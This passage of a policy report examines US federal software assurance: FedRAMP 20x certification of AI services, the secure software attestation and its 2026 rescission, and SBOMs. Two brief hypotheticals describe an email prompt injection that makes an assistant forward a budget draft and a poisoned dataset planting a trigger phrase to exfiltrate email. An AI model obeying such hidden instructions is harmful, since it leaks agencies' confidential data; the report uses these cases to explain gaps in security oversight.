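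The final rules came out in June 2026. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* explains that they replace the impact levels with four classes and become mandatory on January 1, 2027. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly correspond to low, moderate and high. The table shows the 20x certifications that *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported on November 3, 2026.

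| Class | Certified under the final rules | Certified in the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | None reported |
| B (low) | 0 | 12 |
| C (moderate) | 1 | About 14 |
| D (high) | 0 | None; a pilot is due in fiscal year 2027 |

Nearly 100 more products had started the process. This is fast growth for a program that took more than a decade to authorize 300 services, although some of these products may not be authorized.

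FedTech reported that pilot participants got their authorizations in under two months, and that GSA had cut the average authorization time to about five weeks by late fiscal year 2025. The five-week average includes traditional applications, for which FedRAMP (2025) says it cleared the backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days. The average presumably leaves out the provider's preparation, which accounts for most of the 18 to 24 months. RegScale says it was authorized six months after its audit began. That is probably a better guide to what a well-prepared provider can expect, though RegScale sells compliance software and has an interest in promoting automation.

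Reuse by other agencies is harder to assess. In May 2026 most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package, according to FedTech. FedRAMP says agencies widely use the services from the pilots but admits it lacks the data to show this. No cost figures comparable to GAO's have appeared for 20x, so savings for small providers remain only a reasonable expectation.

Critics doubt that the program can still examine what providers send it. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, after the Trump administration's cuts. People who have worked there told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp. The provider also supplies the data behind the indicators and, as before, chooses and pays the assessor. The redesign removed a barrier by letting providers apply without a sponsor, but without one, no agency has to study the service closely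 before FedRAMP approves it. Sponsors did not always do this well, as the GCC High case suggests.

Automated checks might have helped with one of the two Microsoft cases. A daily report on the age of every signing key would have shown that the 2016 key was overdue for replacement, but only if it covered Microsoft's consumer login system, which an assessment of a government email service might well leave out. The GCC High dispute was about the design of a large system built partly on decades-old code, and a count of patched servers would not have settled it. The first pilot was open only to services built for the cloud from the start, so it did not test the approach on a system like GCC High.

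### The fast lane for AI services

FedRAMP gives priority to AI services under 20x and aims to qualify some of them within two months. It admitted AI services to the second pilot even if they had not taken part in the first. OpenAI's ChatGPT now has a pilot certification at Class C and Google's Gemini for Government has one at Class B, while a product from Anthropic is in process. The first service to earn a full Class C certification was also an AI product, Perplexity's search and answer engine. GSA and the Department of Agriculture can use it under the certification. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* gives its price as $0.25 per agency through March 2027.

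The certification covers the security of the service that runs the model. An agency can use it to learn how the provider controls access, logs activity and fixes vulnerabilities. This is useful because employees may paste sensitive documents into a chatbot, and GSA's contract terms for language models rely on FedRAMP to protect such data. The assessment does not test what the model does with a request. Perplexity says the certification brings "source-cited answers" into its certified environment, but FedRAMP does not check whether the sources support the answers.

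Suppose an agency lets a certified AI assistant read and send email. An outsider sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the latest budget draft, and the assistant obeys. The service could still meet all of its security indicators, because every server is patched, the connection is encrypted and the assistant uses only the access the agency gave it. The attack resembles the Trojan horse that ran with Ana's clearance, which the rule against writing down was meant to stop. FedRAMP's indicators may show that an agency can restrict the assistant's access, but they do not show how the assistant behaves within those limits.

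Continuous monitoring has the same limit. A provider that replaces one model with another may have to notify its customers of a significant change. But the data on patches, logins and encryption would look the same even if the new model followed hidden instructions more readily than the old one.

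## The secure software attestation, 2021 to 2026

FedRAMP assessors and Common Criteria laboratories examine what a vendor has already built, but an intruder can tamper with software while the vendor is still building it. In 2020 somebody added malicious code to software from SolarWinds, a maker of network management tools. The code opened a way into federal agencies and large companies, according to Federal Times' *Many software makers will miss Biden's cybersecurity deadline today* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *Newest Software Cybersecurity Rule Draws Jeers from Agencies* adds that the breach went undetected for months. The government responded by requiring vendors to sign a statement about how they develop software. It withdrew the requirement in January 2026.

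### Why checks on the finished product miss tampering

Suppose a vendor's programmers write sound source code for a monitoring tool. A build server turns the code into a program that customers can install. The vendor then digitally signs the program, which lets customers confirm that it came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it since. An intruder who controls the build server can insert extra instructions before the vendor signs. The customer's check succeeds because the signature is genuine, and a reviewer of the source code finds nothing because the extra instructions were never in it.

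A Common Criteria certificate offers little protection against this, because the intruder can wait for the first update after the laboratory's tests. Even if the tested version contained the extra instructions, functional tests would probably miss them, since the product works as described if the hidden code stays inactive. Preventing such an attack depends largely on the security of the vendor's build machines, which a customer can't see.

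### From an executive order to a form

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on May 12, 2021. Several of its more than 55 actions concerned software suppliers. The order stated that commercial software often lacked "adequate controls to prevent tampering by malicious actors". It directed NIST to write guidance on secure development and OMB to require agencies to follow that guidance.

NIST's main response was the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a list of practices for preparing an organization to develop secure software, protecting the code, writing it securely and responding to vulnerabilities. One task is to securely archive each release's files and supporting data so that the vendor can later establish what went into it.

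OMB then made following the guidance a condition of use. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain through Secure Software Development* (M-22-18), issued by OMB director Shalanda Young (2022), required agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to following the government's chosen practices. Agencies had 270 days to collect attestations for software that OMB classed as critical and a year for everything else.

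CISA was supposed to produce a standard form within 120 days, by January 2023, but did not publish a first draft until April 2023. The draft received 110 comments. Agencies therefore had no finished form as the first deadline approached, which Crowell & Moring's *Softening the Blow* dates to June 12, 2023. Three days earlier, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (M-23-16; Young, 2023) postponed collection until three months after the form's approval for critical software and six months after it for other software.

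CISA and OMB released the final form on March 11, 2024. The law firm Wiley's *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors* (2024) gives the new deadlines as June 8 and September 8, 2024, both more than three years after Biden's order.

The requirement still had no standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. In 2023 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, had opened a case to add one. The Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) gave the department's buyers interim procedures because the rule would not be ready by June. Until the rule was issued, the requirement depended on the two OMB memoranda, which a later director could withdraw.

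### What the signatory declared

The company's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the attestation. The signatory declared that "to the best of my knowledge" the company "presently makes consistent use" of certain practices. The table condenses the wording in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024).

| Subject | What the company said it did | How the form qualified it |
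|---|---|---|
| Build environment | Separated and protected the systems used to develop and build software, audited access to them, required multi-factor authentication, encrypted credentials, and monitored for intrusions | Encryption only as far as practicable and based on risk |
| Supply chain | Used automated tools or similar processes to manage the security of its own code and of components from others | A "good-faith effort" |
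| Provenance | Kept records of where its own code and outside components came from | "To the greatest extent feasible" |
| Vulnerabilities | Checked for them continually and before each release, had a policy for dealing with those it found, and accepted reports from outsiders | Speed of response judged partly by the company's own timelines |

The company also promised to notify the agencies that had received the form if it stopped following the practices. Until it gave that notice, the attestation also covered future versions of the product.

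The first row deals most directly with tampering. A vendor that isolates its build server and monitors logins should be harder to attack in the way described above. But a vendor with an undetected intruder could still sign truthfully, because the form covered only the vendor's practices, not whether they had worked. A signature also did not mean that the product was free of known flaws. The vendor needed a policy or process for addressing flaws before release, but the form did not specify what it had to contain.

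This limit is partly a strength, because it avoids Grigg's objection. The form mostly covered facts that a company could check directly, such as whether its staff used multi-factor authentication.

CISA softened the form's text during drafting. The November 2023 draft introduced the phrase about the signatory's knowledge. The final version added the qualification on provenance and let a chief executive delegate the signature. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* notes that some of the final changes matched requests from its industry coalition. Willfully misleading the government on the form could be a crime. The softer text made the form easier for an honest executive to sign, but it also made a false statement harder to prove.

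### Software inside and outside the rule

OMB defined software to include operating systems, applications, cloud services, firmware and any other product containing software. A product developed before September 14, 2022 was exempt until the vendor released a new major version, such as a move from 2.5 to 3.0. Vendors choose their own version numbers, so they had some influence over when the rule applied to an old product. Services that receive continuous updates had no such exemption.

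Agencies did not need attestations for software they had developed themselves or for open-source software they obtained directly at no cost. When a product contained other producers' components, only the vendor of the finished product had to sign, because Young considered it best placed to ensure the product's security.

She also exempted proprietary software that anyone can get for free, such as many web browsers. Users of such software cannot negotiate with its producer, so agencies had no leverage as customers and no practical way to obtain a signature. The exemption applied even though browsers constantly process material from unknown websites, which makes them obvious targets. Agencies still had to assess the risk of using exempt products. Free trials of paid products remained covered, which closed a loophole.

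### What a vendor that fell short could submit

A small company that could not yet require multi-factor authentication on an old build server, for example, had to name the practice it did not follow, describe how it reduced the risk, such as by keeping the server off the internet, and submit a plan with dates for closing the gap. The government calls such a plan a "plan of action and milestones."

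An agency could keep using the software if it found the plan satisfactory. Under the 2023 memorandum, it also had to ask OMB for an extension and enclose the plan. If the agency found the plan unsatisfactory or didn't request the extension, it had to stop using the software. OMB could also grant waivers, but only in exceptional circumstances and for a limited time.

These exceptions resemble the ones that weakened earlier mandates, but this time both OMB and the agency that wanted the product had to consider the request. If several agencies used the same product, OMB could appoint one of them to deal with the vendor for all. The plans were not supposed to become public, which kept unrepaired weaknesses hidden from attackers but also from other customers.

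A vendor could submit an outside firm's assessment instead of signing the declaration, provided the firm was accredited under FedRAMP or approved by the agency. An agency could also require an outside assessment for critical products, so self-attestation was only the minimum.

### An official estimate of three hours and twenty minutes

Federal agencies have to estimate the burden of any form they ask the public to complete. CISA's first estimate, in the April 2023 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023), covered only vendors to its parent department, Homeland Security. It put the cost of a first submission at about $263, based on three hours for a software tester at $67.90 an hour and 20 minutes for a chief information security officer at $177.66 an hour. The department took the three hours from an estimate for another rule, on telecommunications and video surveillance equipment,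 because it judged the work to be similar.

The November version of CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) estimated that 16,688 vendors would submit three forms each and that the total cost would be $13.3 million a year, or about $800 per vendor. Some of its figures are inconsistent. At three hours and twenty minutes each, three forms from every vendor would take about 167,000 hours, but the notice gives 83,432. Its total for resubmitted forms is also about half of what its other figures imply. If the larger numbers are right and the average hourly cost stays the same, the total rises to about $20 million, or $1,200 per vendor.

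The notice also allowed six hours for each of 14,105 plans of action and milestones. If each plan came from a different vendor, CISA expected about 85 percent of the 16,688 vendors to admit at least one gap. Almost half the hours in the official total were for writing these plans.

Even the higher estimate is far below the $1.55 million that cloud providers reported spending on average for FedRAMP. In the hypothetical email server market, a vendor would need to sell 20 copies to recover $1,200, and at least 5,000 to recover the cost of an EAL4 certificate. But a careless vendor could fill in the attestation form as quickly as a careful one, and the agency could use the software as soon as it received a properly signed form.

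Vendors disputed the estimate. *Secure Software Self-Attestation Common Form* (2023), a letter from the Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, called it "wholly unrealistic". It asked CISA to imagine preparing the secretary of homeland security to vouch for the same information under oath. Staff would have to collect information from every part of the department, and managers at several levels would have to check it before it reached the secretary. At a company, lawyers would add another review because the chief executive also faced personal risk.

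The association had an interest in making the burden look large, but its reasoning is convincing for a big company. A company-wide attestation covers every team that writes software, so somebody has to ask each team which practices it follows. CISA kept the estimate of three hours and twenty minutes in the final form. No known study measured how long vendors took, or what they spent to adopt practices they had not followed before. A vendor that needed a new build system would have spent far more on it than on the paperwork, and the rule was meant to encourage that spending.

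### Who complied?

Federal buyers expected trouble from the start. Joanne Woytek ran SEWP, a NASA contract that other agencies use to buy information technology. At an event in January 2023, she warned that most people were not ready, according to Nextgov's *NASA SEWP director echoes concerns over looming deadlines for software providers* (2023). She added that many of the thousands of companies selling software had only two or three employees, and that most "don't know how to spell NIST", Bloomberg Government reported. Her colleague Kanitra Tyler hoped vendors would post their statements publicly or CISA would collect them, so that NASA would not have to.

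A survey published around the June 2024 deadline seemed to confirm these fears, but its sample was small and its sponsor, Lineaje, sells software supply chain security and stood to gain from alarming results. Lineaje questioned just over 100 security professionals, and 65 percent said their companies were unaware of Biden's order. Among companies that knew of it, about half did not know its specific requirements. The survey's headline figure was that 84 percent had not introduced software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are lists of a product's components. That figure is weak evidence about readiness to sign the form, because OMB had let agencies decide whether to require SBOMs.

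Agencies used the form, but collection was only partly centralized. CISA opened an online repository for it on March 18, 2024, as CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024) announced. The Department of Transportation told vendors to email their forms to the department instead of using the repository. The Department of the Interior's *Secure Software Development Attestation* gave vendors the department's own submission instructions, and GSA issued its own version of the form.

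No known public source gives the number of forms that vendors submitted, the share of covered products with an attestation, or the number of extensions and waivers that OMB granted. The federal data catalogue's entry for CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)* marks the repository as non-public. Even a count of its contents would have missed forms that agencies collected by email. In the 2023 memorandum, Young said that OMB would start collecting figures within a year on extensions, waivers, approved plans and products that fell short. If it did, the results are not known to be public. There is also no known case of an agency dropping a product because its vendor would not sign.

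The attestation has a worse public record than earlier programs. Lipner could count Orange Book evaluations, and GAO could count FedRAMP authorizations, but nobody outside the government can tell whether almost every vendor signed the attestation or whether, as CISA's own estimate implied, most submitted plans instead.

A total count of forms would not have shown whether attestation changed vendors' practices or reduced tampering. An opinion article on Federal News Network argued that OMB should not let CISA judge success only by the number of PDF forms submitted, and proposed examining the requirements in agencies' requests for proposals, as the 1991 committee had done. It would be better still to compare vendors' practices before and after they signed, or the number of tampering incidents among vendors that did and did not sign. But incidents like SolarWinds are rare, so a fair comparison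 of incidents might take many years.

### Central checks, ordered and cancelled

Agencies had to plan training for staff who reviewed the forms, but OMB did not require them to test whether the statements were true. In his last week in office, Biden tried to change this with Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). The order told CISA to verify centrally that forms were complete and to notify vendors and agencies of any deficiencies. It also called for contract language requiring vendors to provide the attestations.

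PolicyRisk's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity*, a summary of the order, describes a more ambitious second step. Vendors would submit machine-readable attestations, supporting documents, and a list of their civilian agency customers. CISA would continuously validate a sample. The government would publish the results, naming the vendor and software version, and could refer failures to the attorney general.

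The sampling would have mattered more than the completeness check, which can only find omissions such as a missing signature or an empty field. To validate a statement about build servers, CISA would have had to compare it with evidence of how the vendor ran them. Vendors would not have known whose form CISA would pick, so the program could have discouraged false statements without examining every vendor. Publication would also have helped buyers tell some careful vendors from careless ones, though only as far as the supporting documents were reliable.

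President Trump's Executive Order 14306 (Federal Register, 2025) removed these provisions from Biden's order on June 6, 2025, less than five months after Biden had signed it. The White House said the provisions imposed excessive burdens and micromanaged technical decisions that agencies could make better themselves, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the removal as part of a wider shift away from earlier administrations' efforts to consolidate cybersecurity responsibilities at the federal level. Trump's order passed those responsibilities to industry or dropped them.

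For the time being, agencies still had to collect signed attestations, because that requirement rested on Biden's 2021 order, which Trump had left in place, and on the OMB memoranda. But the plan to check a sample of the attestations was gone.

### "Unproven and burdensome"

OMB ended the mandate on January 23, 2026, less than twenty months after the deadline for critical software and less than seventeen months after the deadline for the rest. M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, by OMB's new director, Russell Vought (2026), rescinded both earlier memoranda. It requires agencies to keep complete inventories of their software and hardware and to develop assurance policies that fit their own risks. Agencies may still ask vendors for the form or for an SBOM, but they no longer have to.

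Vought described the old policy as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He added that it diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their needs and ignored threats from insecure hardware.

"Unproven" is fair, since no known evidence shows that the attestation made software safer. But OMB itself had promised to collect figures on the policy, and the memorandum cites none. A policy can be unproven without having failed if nobody measured it or gave it time to work.

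The claim about displaced investment is plausible for some vendors. A small company that spends a week on legal review has a week less for fixing bugs. But many of the listed practices are themselves security investments. A vendor that turned on multi-factor authentication to be able to sign also gained some protection. Nobody has shown how much vendors spent on lawyers and how much on better build systems.

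OMB's complaint about tailoring is less convincing. The 2022 memorandum already let agencies demand outside assessments, SBOMs and other evidence for important products. The form set a minimum, although collecting thousands of copies may well have taken staff time that agencies could have spent on the riskiest products. The point about hardware is mostly right, because the old policy covered firmware but did not address how vendors secured their devices' physical components.

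The main objection to the new policy is that it gave up a common standard. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) calls the form one of the few cybersecurity requirements that were the same for contractors at every agency. Companies now have to track the requirements of each agency or even each contract. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* makes the same point. Both law firms advise contractors, so they benefit when the rules become more complicated, but vendors themselves had asked for uniformity. In November 2022, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, urged OMB to use a single form for all agencies.

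Whether the burden on vendors grows depends on how many agencies still ask for attestations and how much their forms differ. A vendor with 20 agency customers could previously send all of them the same statement, which took a little over three hours by the official estimate. The vendor would now spend almost 17 hours if five of those agencies wrote their own forms and each took as long, and no time if none of the 20 asked. Different wording adds to the burden, since a company that meets the common form's terms may not meet another agency's.

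A common minimum can also influence products in ways that separate requirements may not. A vendor that sells one version to everybody has a reason to protect its build system if every agency asks about it, but may decide that the business is not worth the trouble if only a few do. The attestation might have reached other customers, as the C2 rating did, because securing a build system protects everyone who uses the software built on it, though no known data show that this happened.

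### Requirements since January 2026

Law firms initially expected agencies to keep using the form. Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) predicted that contractors would continue to receive it, or contract-specific requests, until agencies developed broader guidance. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that some agencies had already been using modified versions, and it expected more to appear.

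There is little evidence of what agencies then did. The Department of Transportation's instructions for vendors were still online in February 2026, and NASA's *Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Resources and Knowledge* was still online in June. Agencies may leave such pages up after they stop asking for the form, so this is only weak evidence of continued use. GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024) is cleared under the paperwork rules until March 31, 2027, which would let GSA keep collecting it. As of late 2026, no known survey shows how many agencies require an attestation, have written their own or have stopped asking for one.

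The FAR case that might have put the requirement into contracts was still open when Vought issued his memorandum, and Davis Wright Tremaine doubted that the case would move forward. Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts noted that the new memorandum does not define "software" and so may be narrower than the old one. The memorandum also does not address attestations that vendors had already signed, which by their own terms apply to later versions of the software until the vendor gives notice.

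## Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components. It is most useful when somebody finds a flaw in a component that thousands of products share. OMB let each agency decide whether to ask vendors for an SBOM both before and after its January 2026 memorandum.

### Four components and seven fields

Suppose an agency buys RecordFinder, a fictional program for searching scanned records. RecordFinder includes PageReader, which reads the scans, and SearchKit, which indexes them. SearchKit includes Log4j, a real open-source component that many Java programs use to log events. A simplified SBOM for RecordFinder might look like this.

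| Supplier | Component | Version | Unique identifier | Included in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme Records | RecordFinder | 4.2 | recordfinder@4.2 | The product itself |
| Gamma Imaging | PageReader | 2.0 | pagereader@2.0 | RecordFinder |
| Beta Search | SearchKit | 3.1 | searchkit@3.1 | RecordFinder |
| Apache Software Foundation | Log4j | 2.14.1 | log4j-core@2.14.1 | SearchKit |

The columns are five of the seven fields in the US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), which Biden's 2021 order commissioned. The other two fields record who compiled the SBOM and when. Most SBOMs use one of two open formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, so that a program can search thousands of them at once and look up each identifier in a database of known flaws.

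An SBOM could meet the 2021 minimum without the Log4j row. The vendor had to list only the top-level components, here PageReader and SearchKit, with enough detail for someone to find out what they contained. It also had to mark where its knowledge ended. The department accepted incomplete lists because vendors could not always learn from their own suppliers what the components contained.

The list of fields has since grown. The table compares the 2021 minimum with CISA's draft for public comment, *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025), and the final version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), dated July 29, 2026.

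| | 2021 minimum | Added in the 2025 draft | Added in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| About each component | Supplier, name, version, unique identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash, license | Hash algorithm |
| About the SBOM | Author, timestamp | Tool name, generation context | Author's signature, SBOM version, tool version, format name, format version |
| Total number of fields | 7 | 11 | 17 |

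A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that led the 2021 work, had proposed including hashes from the start. The department left them as a recommendation, partly because a component's source code and its finished program give different values. A hash would not have exposed the SolarWinds tampering if the vendor had calculated it after the intruder altered the program.

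The generation context shows whether the SBOM was created before, during or after the build, which matters because a build can pull in a different version of a component than the programmers expected. CISA also replaced "supplier" with "producer" because vendors had been unsure whether "supplier" included companies that only distribute software.

The most important change is that the 2026 version calls for every component to be listed, including those nested inside others, so the Log4j row should now be there. If a component with a new flaw is missing from a product's SBOM, a customer should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect the product. Like the earlier versions, the 2026 version is guidance and creates no new federal requirement.

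### An hour with the Log4j flaw

In December 2021 the public learned of a serious flaw in Log4j. When vulnerable versions, including 2.14.1, logged text, they treated certain phrases in it as instructions. For example, an attacker could type such a phrase into a search box, and if the program logged the search, Log4j could contact a server the attacker controlled and run code from it.

Suppose an agency used 400 software products that month and had a complete, current SBOM for each. A single search would have shown which products contained a vulnerable version of Log4j. If there were 60, the agency could have set the other 340 aside and, within an hour, had a list of the 60 with the vendor to call and the component that had brought Log4j into each. Without SBOMs, it would have had to ask every vendor or scan its own machines, and a vendor that had never heard of Log4j might not have known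 that SearchKit contained it.

The agency still would not have known whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in RecordFinder. SearchKit might log only its own error messages, so that nothing a user types reaches Log4j. The vendor might have removed the vulnerable part of Log4j, or the agency's firewall might stop the server from contacting outside machines. The SBOM would look the same in each case. It also would not show whether somebody had already broken in. The agency would need a separate inventory to find the computers that run RecordFinder.

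The Commerce Department knew of this limit in 2021. It cited vendors' data suggesting that only a relatively small share of vulnerable components put anyone at risk where they are installed. Its remedy was a second document, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), in which the vendor states whether a particular flaw affects a particular product. If the vendor reports "not affected", the agency need not pursue that flaw in that product.

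A VEX statement saves a lot of work, but the agency has to trust that the vendor investigated properly and reported honestly. The agency can check for itself that the product contains Log4j, but it usually can't confirm that the flaw is harmless there. During an active attack, it would be sensible to treat all 60 products as vulnerable until the vendors answer, starting with those reachable from the internet.

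Cloud services are harder to cover. In 2021 the department recommended only that cloud providers confirm they keep an SBOM internally and can act on it. CISA still had no settled answer in 2026, because providers change their services so often that a new SBOM for every change might overwhelm both sides.

### Different tools, different lists

The Log4j example assumed complete SBOMs. Vendors usually generate them with software tools, and several recent studies have tested how well these tools work.

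Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three widely used SBOM tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, all popular on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each SBOM with the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every component the project installs. The table shows the average share of those components that each tool listed.

| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
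|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The low JavaScript figures exaggerate the tools' shortcomings because Syft and Trivy leave out many components that programmers use only for development, such as testing tools, whereas the researchers counted everything in the lockfile. An agency looking for Log4j in a finished product may not care about testing tools, but somebody concerned about tampering would want them listed because attackers have also targeted development tools. The standards do not settle which components belong in an SBOM.

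Syft does not apply its rule consistently. In one project it listed all 2,249 components needed to run the software and none of the 4,930 used for development. In two other projects, which used different package managers, it listed both kinds in full. A customer comparing SBOMs from two vendors could mistake this difference for a difference between the products.

When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, and cdxgen's coverage of the Rust projects fell to 3.2 percent. An empty SBOM is dangerous if a program takes it to mean that the product has no vulnerable components.

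Tools also identify the same component differently. For one component that a project had taken directly from GitHub, Trivy gave the version number, cdxgen gave a code identifying a particular state of the source, and Syft gave a web address. A search for the version number would have found the component in only one of the three SBOMs. Tools sometimes also list components that do not exist. Cdxgen looks for component names and versions in the project's files, and in some cases it mistook text in a programmer's comment for a component called "for@license".

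Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found even lower agreement in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*. They ran six tools on 3,287 GitHub projects in C or C++, Java and Python, which yielded 55,444 SBOMs. On average, the tools agreed on only 7.84 to 12.77 percent of the packages, depending on the language. Some of that disagreement may come from naming and scope, as in the JavaScript projects. The researchers ran the tools in October 2024 and again a year later, and the main problems remained. Newer versions of a tool often disagreed with older ones.

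Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, examined the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically for 1,000 projects in each of ten programming languages. None of the 10,000 fully met the 2021 minimum, because none named the components' suppliers. The three tools that Prado and colleagues tested never filled in that field either. The name, identifier and version are enough to search for Log4j, but without the supplier's name it is harder to work out whom to contact.

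*Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes research showing that an attacker could manipulate an SBOM's contents by exploiting the way SBOM generation tools read a project's files.

Even small gaps in an SBOM weaken its main benefit. Suppose the tools list 90 percent of components and miss the rest at random. The agency's search would then find about 54 of the 60 products that contain the vulnerable version of Log4j. The agency could start with those 54, but to find the other six it would have to check all 346 products the search did not return.

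The 2021 document asked customers to tolerate occasional honest mistakes in SBOMs. CISA dropped that request in 2026 on the grounds that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate", which fits poorly with the evidence. CISA's claim may be true of a vendor that generates its SBOM during the build and checks the result. The studies ran freely available tools on open-source code, and no known study measures what commercial vendors deliver to agencies. But a vendor that runs one of these tools and sends the output unchecked could easily deliver an incomplete list. CISA's new signature field would not help, because a vendor can sign an incorrect list.

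### A busy market for tools

SBOMs have created a sizeable industry. One count cited by Prado and colleagues found that 54 of the tools it covered, or 64 percent, generate SBOMs. A directory for the CycloneDX format now has more than 288 entries. Generating a basic SBOM costs almost nothing, since Syft and Trivy are free and GitHub can produce one automatically. The expense comes from making sure the list is right and keeping it current with every release.

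Surveys of SBOM adoption differ. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90 percent of 341 organizations were implementing SBOMs or planning to, whereas most companies in Lineaje's smaller survey had not introduced them. Both results could be right, because the 90 percent includes organizations that were only planning to implement SBOMs. Like Lineaje, the Linux Foundation had an interest in the results, since it backs the SPDX format.

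It is even less clear how often buyers use the SBOMs they receive. No known study has counted how many agencies load them into vulnerability-tracking software, or how many leave them in a contract file. CISA says an SBOM is only data until an agency does something with it.

Vendors have two main reasons to resist providing SBOMs. One is the work of issuing a new SBOM for every release and answering questions about flaws that turn out to be harmless. The other is that an SBOM may show competitors how a product works and show attackers which outdated components it contains. The 2021 document therefore let vendors share SBOMs only with particular customers, as long as those customers could use the data in their security tools. The 2026 version asks vendors to distinguish between what they don't know and what they are withholding, and customers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if essential data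 is missing.

In principle, SBOMs could ease the lemons problem. A buyer who sees that a vendor still ships a component with a serious flaw years after a fix came out learns something about how careful that vendor is. But counting known flaws alone can mislead buyers. The Commerce Department noted that a product with more reported vulnerabilities may be less risky, because researchers are examining it and the vendor is dealing with what they find. There is no known evidence that SBOMs have led buyers to change products or vendors to replace old components sooner.

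### From purchasing condition to product law

Other parts of the US government made SBOMs compulsory where OMB had not. Under a law passed in December 2022, makers of internet-capable medical devices must include an SBOM when they ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell a device. In August 2024 the US Army directed its program offices to require SBOMs in most new contracts involving software.

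The FDA's rule is harder to avoid than the Army's. A vendor that dislikes an Army clause can sell to other customers, and a program office that badly wants the product has a reason to look for an exception. A device maker must get the FDA's permission to sell to any American hospital, and the official reviewing the application does not need the device. OMB's 2026 memorandum did not affect this law.

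The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, making SBOMs mandatory from December 2027 for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must keep the SBOM in the product's technical documentation and show it to regulators on request, but they do not have to publish it, so customers may never see it. Like the 2021 American minimum, the law only requires the SBOM to list top-level components, so RecordFinder's SBOM could comply without mentioning Log4j.

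The EU law is much of the reason the idea survived abroad after Washington lost interest in common requirements for software vendors. It applies to nearly everyone who sells software in the European market, even if the customer is not a government, and a new budget director cannot withdraw it with a memorandum. Global vendors will have to produce SBOMs for Europe anyway, so American agencies can easily ask for copies. Prado and colleagues warn, however, that a vendor's choice of tool could cause it to break the law without noticing.

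Governments also find SBOMs easier to share than certificates. A country that accepts a foreign Common Criteria certificate has to trust the foreign laboratory, but it can check an SBOM itself. Fifteen agencies from 13 other countries helped write CISA's 2026 version, which came out six months after OMB's memorandum. Germany and India have published their own technical requirements, and Japan has issued guidance for software suppliers.

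### Bills of materials for AI

An ordinary SBOM for an AI product would list its software libraries but might include nothing useful about the model. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", to supplement the ordinary list. The elements fall into seven groups, which cover the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act contains parallel duties that will be binding.

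For each model, the developer would give its name, version, producer and license, a hash of its weights (the numbers that training produces), the model it was derived from, and the training techniques used. For each dataset, the developer would state where the data came from, how it was collected and labelled, and whether it includes personal or other sensitive information. The table shows what an agency could learn from some of these elements.

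| Element | What the agency could find out | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Whether it has the same model that somebody else tested | How the model behaves in situations nobody tested |
| Lineage | Whether the model descends from one with a known problem | Whether the problem survived further training |
| Dataset provenance | Whether training used data that somebody later found to be tampered with | What the model learned from that data |
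| Training techniques | Whether the developer trained the model on human feedback, for example | Whether the training had the intended effect |
| Security controls | Whether the developer uses filters against hidden instructions | How often an attack gets past them |

Suppose researchers discover that someone planted examples in a public dataset to make models forward confidential email whenever a message contains a certain phrase. An agency with complete AI SBOMs could quickly find every model trained on that dataset, just as it could have used software SBOMs to find Log4j. It would then need to know whether the planted examples had affected each one. With Log4j, a programmer could usually read the code and check whether outside text reached the flawed function. Nobody can read a model's weights as reliably, so the agency would have to test each model, and it might miss the problem if it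 didn't know the phrase.

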